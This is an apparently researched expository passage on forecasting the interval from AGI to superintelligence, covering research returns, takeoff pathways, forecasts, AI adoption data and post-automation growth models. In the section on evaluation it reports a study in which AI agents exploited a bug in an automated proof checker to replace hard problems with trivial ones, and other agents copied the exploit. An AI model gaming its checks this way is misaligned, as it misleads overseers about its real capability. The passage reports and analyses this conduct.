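Tadepalli estimates the returns on each from recent growth rates. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

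The estimate for capability uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. With rounded inputs, the calculation is:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

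In the numerator, 1.31 describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, 0.46 is the share of the horizon's growth due to software, and 1.93 is that growth on the logarithmic scale. In the denominator, 0.39 reflects how strongly unfinished tasks hold back the others, and 0.86 is again the growth in staff. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range.

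| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The four estimates behind the 0.92 range from 0.09 to 1.17, which correspond to efficiency gains of about 9% to 220% a year. With the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues use, efficiency returns would be about 1.3, although that gain is in the efficiency of training AI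 and the model requires the efficiency of running it.

The model leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress severely. It also assumes that AI never automates all of research, and it treats better-than-human research taste only as a gain in efficiency. Both choices could make it underestimate acceleration. Ord shows that the long-run outcome depends on how returns behave at levels of ability that nobody has yet reached, so even perfect data on recent returns would not be enough to predict it. He treats measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and 1.07 is only slightly above 1.

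The choice of measure makes estimation harder. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon could become infinite once an AI reliably completed every task of the kind METR tests, even if the AI still lacked other abilities, such as learning from few examples. Ord therefore thinks it is probably the wrong measure for tracking an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli relies on it, and AI Futures Project does so mainly to estimate when coding will be automated.

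### Other pathways and sources of friction

Growth in effective compute is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four, which could all happen at once:

- **Scaling.** Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data. Even if each AGI stayed at human level, running millions or billions of fast copies might amount to superintelligence.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace today's neural networks or training procedures with something substantially better. This is close to impossible to forecast.
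- **Groups of AIs.** Many AGIs divide up work as people do in companies or markets. They could share information much faster than people, but it is unclear whether copies of one model would gain as much from teamwork as people with different skills do.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI improves AI by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing data that later systems learn from, or by specialising and using the resources this saves to expand.

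Scaling is the only route to superintelligence with a record long enough for forecasters to extrapolate. The other routes could make the interval shorter than an estimate based on effective compute, while several kinds of friction could make it longer. Genewein and colleagues list seven kinds of friction but do not estimate the size of most of them.

A shortage of money, chips or energy would have the clearest effect, because it would slow the growth of computing power. In the table above, a 10,000-fold gap takes 6.1 years to close instead of 4 if investment stops growing, and 8.4 years if chips also stop improving and only algorithms advance. Slow data transfer between chips could also leave much of the computing power idle. More efficient methods, or revenue from AI, could relieve these shortages.

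Data is another limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, which would slow the training of larger models. Developers can partly replace this text with data from simulations, from AI systems practising tasks, and from models that use extra computation to improve their own answers. Training repeatedly on unfiltered AI output can make models worse, so the replacement data has to be high quality. Nobody knows how much time the shortage would add.

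Research also gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it could supply 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost in little more than a year. They conclude that the growing difficulty may slow progress only slightly, at least in the thinking part of research. But Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, which means that the growing difficulty almost cancels out the gains from better software. In either case, experiments also take time.

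Today's neural networks may also not be enough, even with additions such as longer memory and learning on the job. Progress would then have to wait for a new method, and the growth rate of computing power could not be used to predict how long that would take. Genewein and colleagues think that the current approach might instead evolve fairly smoothly as developers add components, and that AI short of AGI could help find a replacement.

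Another possible limit is what they call the abstraction barrier. AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and it may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. For example, a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. If AI has to test new concepts in the physical world, the time taken by chemical reactions and laboratory work would limit its speed. The barrier might hold back individual systems while large groups of them continued to improve. AI's recent results in mathematics do not rule out the barrier, because proofs do not require physical experiments.

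Evaluation may be the most immediate obstacle to recursive improvement. An AI can improve itself only if something reliably measures whether a change helped, and people cannot easily check work that is beyond them. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which suggests AI could help police such systems. Without better checks, a self-improving AI might get better at passing tests without becoming more capable.

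The remaining source of delay is a deliberate slowdown, whose length would depend on political decisions. These delays cannot simply be added together, because they overlap. A chip shortage, for example, would also limit experiments and the production of synthetic data.

### Current forecasts

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the original *AI 2027* scenario as an intelligence explosion that passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* predicted when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder" for its own use, which is a higher bar than the later model's Automated Coder.

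The December 2025 revision lengthened the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence, but left a 38% chance that it would be as short as the old median. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, then used his judgement to adjust the model's results. He raised the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year from 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%, according to AI Futures Project. His main reasons were that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments.

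In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a median of two years for the same path and an 80th percentile of about ten. The episode came out in August, but his figures appear to be from early in the year.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Probably under 1 year |
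| *AI 2027* scenario, 2025 | Full automation of coding | AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task | About 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Lifland, 2026 interview | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80% within about 10 |
| Lifland, 2026 interview | Automated Coder | AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Median about 1.25 years |

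Lifland counts an AI as superintelligent if it is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of a typical one. The definition from Genewein and colleagues is harder to meet because it requires outperforming an organisation of tens of thousands of experts, so Lifland's time estimates may be too short for a forecaster who uses it.

Lifland's median dates, 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2036 for superintelligence, are four years apart rather than two. He told AXRP this is because both distributions have long tails. A small chance of very long delays can push back the median date of the later milestone more than it changes the typical wait.

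In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but changed position largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The forecast ends at expert-level AI, so it doesn't cover how long superintelligence would take after that.

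The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate held on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The interval could still be short on Erdil's dates if transformative AI also arrives late. To estimate the interval from either view, a forecaster would need to know when Patel and Erdil expect AI to be able to transform the economy and when they expect it to surpass large organisations.

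Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share methods and people. Lifland has reviewed Davidson's model, the AI Futures Project's model builds on the same tradition, and both Ord and Tadepalli thank Davidson for comments. Lifland's figures are still the most useful starting point for a calculation, because they give a distribution for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland puts about 30% probability on less than one year, another 30% on one to three years, and roughly 20% on more than ten. A forecaster who starts the interval at a different milestone has to add or subtract the time between the two milestones.

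## Estimating how fast earlier systems are adopted

People may start using AI for a job years after it can do the work, and the effects may take even longer to appear in economic statistics. To estimate how much of the economy AI reaches before superintelligence, a forecaster needs to know how much of the total delay comes before adoption and how much comes after.

### Four delays

A developer first has to turn a new ability into a product that works reliably outside the laboratory. People then have to start using the product, and organisations have to rearrange work around it. Measured productivity may rise only some time after that. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes similar stages and what limits the speed of each. The table adapts his stages and adds the delay before measured productivity rises.

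| Delay | What causes it | How to track it |
|---|---|---|
| From ability to product | Unreliable systems, and details of real jobs that tests leave out | Trials with working professionals |
| From product to first use | Time to learn the product, safety concerns | Surveys of people and firms |
| From first use to reorganised work | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Hours, tasks and business functions that involve AI |
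| From reorganised work to measured productivity | Up-front costs, and investment that statistics miss | Output per hour worked |

These delays overlap, and some may not recur with every new model. A firm that has spent two years connecting an AI model to its records and retraining its staff might switch to a better model in a day. AI could therefore spread faster than a forecaster would predict by adding up all four delays for each new system.

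### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the most reluctant users remain. The logistic curve describes this S shape:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, m is the date when half of them have, and k sets the speed. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, s/(1 − s), equals exp(k(t − m)), so its logarithm rises by k every year. The ratio is 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, which means that the rise from 10% to 90% takes

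2 ln 9 / k = 4.39 / k years

Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about nine years if k is 0.5 and 44 years if k is 0.1. The earlier rise from 1% to 10% takes 2.40/k years, so a technology can be on sale for a long time before it seems to spread at all.

Two surveys that ask the same question are enough to estimate k:

k = [ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁/(1 − s₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

The forecaster also has to assume a ceiling on adoption. If only 60% of firms would ever profit from a product, the formula should use shares of that 60%. Early data are little help in estimating the ceiling, because curves with quite different ceilings look almost the same near the bottom. The curve also has a constant k, which is doubtful for AI because the product keeps improving while it spreads.

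### Electricity and computers

According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station dates from 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920. Computers also spread slowly. The microprocessor came out in 1971, yet people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric lighting and the home computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. The economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their effect did not show up there until the mid-1990s.

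*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws on the economic historian Paul David to explain why the gains from electricity took so long. Factory owners saved little when they first installed electric power. They saved much more when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so industries had to experiment.

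The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related effect, the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips or stagnates before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 workers has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Its measured productivity falls because it produces 5% less with the same payroll. If the new methods then raise output to 10% above the original level, measured productivity rises 16% from its low point. The statistics understate productivity while the firm invests and overstate it later, because they don't count the redesign as an investment. Weak productivity figures in the first years of a technology are therefore poor evidence that it will have little effect.

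### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Much of their argument is about safety. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Organisations have reason to be careful with more complex methods. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

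Real-world learning is also slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took a few hours to learn chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, because developers could test each new version on more roads only after the previous one had proved safe enough. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and privacy rules limit what it can share. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, each industry, and sometimes each organisation, may therefore have to go through its own cycle of trying and improving a product.

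The essay's other main point is that people are slow to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They also argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the bottlenecks are in other parts. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

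Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about AI's abilities is out of date. The essay calls AI's effect on real software engineering modest, which is no longer true at the companies that build AI. But their argument is mostly about what happens after a system is capable, so better systems alone do not refute it. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

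### The case for fast diffusion

Factories had to buy motors and put up new buildings to benefit from electricity. AI reaches workers through computers they already have, and a developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to change how they work.

A more serious objection is that capable AI could do much of the integration itself. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, so employers wouldn't have to redesign jobs around it as they did with earlier technologies. An AI agent could read a firm's documents, connect its databases and learn its procedures much as a new employee does. Inference Magazine likewise expects most deployment difficulties to shrink as models become able to work on their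 own for longer. It still expects people to carry legal liability and do the parts of a job that need a human presence, such as reassuring a patient.

Newman also points out that adoption does not have to be unanimous. Start-ups, lightly regulated countries, and companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI early and take business from cautious competitors.

Adoption could also jump when quality passes a threshold. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. A firm might have no use for the first system and hand the whole task to the third, although the difference per step looks small.

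### Adoption in 2026

Surveys of people give fairly similar results. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that, in a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, the share who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, and the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. In a separate government survey in March, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks. Of those users, 70% had used it in the previous week and 24% had used it every day, or about 39% and 13% of all workers.

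Estimates for businesses range much more widely. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) considers the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey the best source for the share of American firms that use AI. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), the survey's figure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Measured adoption jumped, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable.

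Under the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put adoption at 17% to 20% of firms between December and early May, while 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Adoption had reached 24.6% by early October, slightly above that expectation, according to a chart of the same survey in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that adoption among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six most recent surveys. Later results may not be fully comparable, because since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for all AI.

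Other business figures are higher, largely because they give large firms more weight. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which Allen also analyses, found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

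Payment records give a different estimate again. More than half of the customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) applies this figure to all businesses, which Ramp's customers do not represent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the figure as 55.9% and compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations. More than a third of those respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

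| Measure of business adoption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US labour force working at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

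Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist with tasks that people still did.

The figures for individual tasks are the most useful for judging how far AI has spread. In the survey behind Equitable Growth's article, nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of their occupation's main tasks and said which ones AI regularly helped with. More than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks had at least a fifth of workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had at least half. Use was highest for reading documents for technical information, at 61% of workers. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect samples from patients.

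### Why many users can mean small effects

The total time that AI saves is the product of three numbers:

share of hours saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours that AI assists × time saved per assisted hour

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures for the second quarter of 2026. In a typical week 39.2% of workers used generative AI for work, it assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and it saved 2.2% of them. The average user therefore had AI's help for about 16% of their working time and saved roughly a third of an hour for each hour assisted:

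0.392 × 0.16 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022

AI would save 5.6% of work hours if every worker used it as lightly as current users do, and 17.5% if every worker used it for half of their hours. Forecasters who look only at the number of users will therefore miss most of the growth still to come and overestimate the effect so far.

All of this relies on what workers report, but the Census Bureau's household survey gives a similar result. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four, and 15% more than four. Another 10% said it saved no time, and 3% said they needed extra time. If we use the midpoint of each range, and six hours for the top one, the average saving is about two hours. Averaged over all workers, that is again about 2% of a 38-hour week.

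Saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce something. According to the quarterly series in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of hours saved rose from 1.62% in early 2025 to 2.16% a year later. Even if people used all the saved time productively, that increase could have added at most about half a percentage point to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

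Most employers report little effect from AI so far. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said it had not affected productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, again about half a percentage point a year. When the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter how AI had changed their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit, though it is unknown what their profits would have been without it.

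### Testing the two cases

The logistic formula makes these trends comparable. The table is based on the assumptions that every firm and worker could eventually adopt AI, that AI could eventually be used in every hour of work, and that the hours series covers the same seven quarters as the survey of workers.

| Measure | Change | k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old question | 3.7% to about 10%, September 2023 to late 2025 | 0.5 | 9 |
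| US firms, new question | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 33% to 45%, August 2024 to May 2026 | 0.29 | 15 |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% to 6.3%, 2024 to mid-2026 | 0.26 | 17 |

These estimates are rough. For example, the 15-year estimate falls to 11 if only 70% of workers would ever use AI. Still, the estimates suggest that adoption takes one to two decades, which is probably faster than electricity and much slower than the sudden uptake that some timelines assume. On the present trend, AI would assist half of all work hours in about ten years.

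The comparison with computers is less clear. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey of workers, found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Overall, they found it had spread faster than either computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and people who bought one probably used it a lot, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. They think AI may well have spread more slowly if measured by hours of use.

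The task data support each side in different jobs. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of which jobs AI could help with predicts 61%. Privacy rules and the harm errors can do probably explain much of the difference, and a more capable model would not remove the rules. About half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double the prediction. Adoption seems to be quick where workers can decide how to do their jobs. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so depth of use should keep growing even without better models.

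There is less evidence about whether AI can integrate itself. In 2025 OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere to help install its systems, which suggests that integration still needed people. The clearest example of fast adoption is research inside AI companies such as Anthropic, but their staff are unusually skilled and they are lightly regulated, so they are a poor guide to how fast hospitals or courts would adopt AI.

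Thresholds seem to matter for individual products. Use of ChatGPT's thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began to select them automatically, because users no longer had to learn when to choose them. The national figures show no comparable jump, though a jump in one industry could be too small to appear in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that use is shallow and that most firms have barely reorganised. Their forecast that adoption will take decades is less secure, because it relies on precedents that required much more physical construction, and present trends already point to the short end of that range. A forecaster could reasonably start with a k of about 0.3 for hours of work, and test values two or three times as high in case better AI removes some of the delays.

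### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI revenue to test views about takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, he argued, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, they should earn less before then, but people who expect a fast takeoff rarely specify how much less. Christiano suggested spreading their prediction evenly, in logarithms, from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. The range contains six tenfold steps, so each has a probability of one sixth. Once annual revenue reaches R dollars, the share of the prediction that remains possible is

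(13 − log₁₀ R) / 6

Slow takeoff implies that revenue will pass all of these levels, so the odds of slow takeoff rise by a factor of 1 divided by the remaining share.

| Annual revenue | Share of the fast-takeoff prediction still possible | Shift in the odds towards slow takeoff | Chance of fast takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 67% | 1.5 times | 40% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 times | 33% |
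| $68 billion | 36% | 2.8 times | 27% |
| $100 billion | 33% | 3 times | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 6 times | 14% |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, so the whole industry is further down the table. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

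The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejected the test. He expects a fast takeoff but doubts that large language models are an early form of AGI, so his expectation implies nothing about how much money they will make. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which does not predict the half-life of tritium, though nobody counts this against the law. Byrnes had not forecast the even spread, which Christiano came up with. Byrnes also thought the early steps were too easy. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and people had known for decades that software could do some of it, so passing $1 billion should not have surprised anyone.

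Christiano replied that if systems short of AGI transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that earlier systems will not have such large effects, he argued, and should be able to say where those systems' revenue will level off. He asked what principle would allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. He accepted one exception, for people who expect AGI so soon that earlier systems have no time to grow. He conceded that no revenue figure could count in favour of fast takeoff in the same way, but thought this was unavoidable when one side predicts an early event and the other a late one.

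Byrnes is right that the result depends on an arbitrary range. If the top of the range is $100 trillion, which Christiano also considered, revenue of $68 billion shifts the odds by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8. A forecaster who always expected language models to earn $1 trillion and then level off has no reason to update yet. But Christiano's request for a stated ceiling is fair, and Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year means forecasters may soon be able to test one. Revenue of $68 billion is still less than 0.1% of world output, far below the levels where the two views clearly conflict.

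Revenue is also an imperfect measure of adoption. As Allen notes, heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering might be enough to justify the industry's investment. Revenue could then grow very quickly while most occupations changed little.

### A checklist of adoption assumptions

Many arguments about AI timelines depend on a forecast of adoption without stating it. A reader can look for these assumptions:

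- What counts as adoption. In mid-2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted only 6.3% of work hours.
- Whose adoption the figure describes. A survey that counts every firm equally gives a much lower number than one that counts employees.
- When the clock starts. Counting from an invention, from the first product or from 10% adoption can change the answer by decades.
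- The ceiling. An argument may assume that AI will eventually do all work, including physical tasks and jobs that the law reserves for people.
- The speed, and whether it stays constant. A forecast of near-complete adoption within three years implies a k of about 1.5, roughly three times the present rate for firms and six times the rate for work hours.
- Which delays better AI removes. More capable systems may need less help with integration, but they do not automatically shorten a regulator's approval process.
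- Whether each new model starts from zero or inherits the users and connections of the last one.
- What happens to the time saved. It adds to output only if people put it to productive use and nothing else in the process holds them back.
- Whether the evidence concerns adoption at all. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of experts with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and they attribute part of the gap to deployment. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and disregard adoption, so those 69 years do not measure how long AI takes to spread.

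## Estimating economic growth after superintelligence

The faster the economy grows after superintelligence arrives, the less time earlier AI systems have to spread. Nobody has observed an economy with superintelligence, so forecasters rely on models of what limits growth today. The forecasters disagree mainly about how long human labour would remain scarce and how much that scarcity would affect growth.

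### Why full automation could speed up growth

A bakery that buys a second oven gains little if it has only enough bakers for one. Similarly, giving a country's workers more and more machines adds less and less to output, so higher saving cannot raise growth for long. If machines could do the bakers' work too, the economy could use its own output to make both ovens and bakers, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much. With unchanged technology, growth would then be

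growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new machines and buildings, and depreciation is the share of existing ones that wears out each year. The table shows how much the result depends on these inputs.

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3% | 21 years |
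| 50% | 1/3 | 5% | 12% | 6.3 years |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 1 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 30% | 2.6 years |

The values in the top row are close to those of rich countries today, so full automation does not guarantee fast growth. It makes fast growth possible because a shortage of workers no longer limits investment. People might then save more. Each unit of capital might also produce more, since machines can work around the clock and need no offices. But chips and robots may wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings.

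Better technology would raise growth further. Suppose people save half of output, capital depreciates by 5% a year, and output per unit of capital starts at 1/3 and rises 20% a year. Output then grows 34% in the first year and 64% five years later. If AI does the research behind these improvements, a larger economy can pay for more AIs to do research, and technology improves faster still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a review for the research group Epoch AI, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

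*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could achieve a century of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort would therefore grow far faster once AI does as much research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to lead to explosive industrial growth too. But they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

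### How fast robots, factories and power can double

A superintelligence could design a factory in an hour, but people or machines would still have to build it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could copy itself using existing production methods. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes AGI that can control robots, but no superintelligence or other new technology.

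The estimate uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace workers, then calculates how fast output could grow if the economy reinvested as much as possible. Output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

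Binder thinks natural resources would not stop this growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several-fold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

These rates apply once the automated economy exists. Today's factories are set up to make consumer goods, and the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two, which means growth of 19% a year followed by 41%.

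Recent growth in robot production is much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot, with large differences between types. A shortage of high-precision reducers (gears that slow a motor's rotation and increase its force) currently limits production of humanoid robots to around 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times present output, which implies that around 17,000 are now made each year. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. Going from 17,000 humanoids a year to 20 million takes about ten doublings, which would take 30 years at the average pace, or five years if production doubled every six months.

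Investors would have a strong reason to fund robot production. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. This return would fall as robots became common and lowered the price of the work they do. Superintelligence might find designs that avoid scarce parts. But production cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open, so the first doubling of the economy would probably take longer than later ones.

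### Growth before full automation

Growth might accelerate well before AI can do all work. *GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that links investment in AI, the share of work AI can do and the resulting economic growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the model's default simulations, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do around 50% to 70% of them. Partial automation can raise growth this much because AI labour can multiply much faster than the human workforce, and people can move to the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

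Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers cannot move between tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The default simulation also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The prediction is so high partly because the model puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Including developers' incentives and investors' doubts reduces this to about 15% of output, still far more than actual spending. The model also leaves out slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots for physical work. It could underestimate growth in other respects, since it excludes general improvements in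 productivity and an explosion in AI software that needs no extra chips. GATE therefore gives some reason to think growth could accelerate before full automation, but its dates are not usable as forecasts.

### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth usually argue that the tasks that improve least will hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. Suppose output depends equally on design and construction, and combines them as follows:

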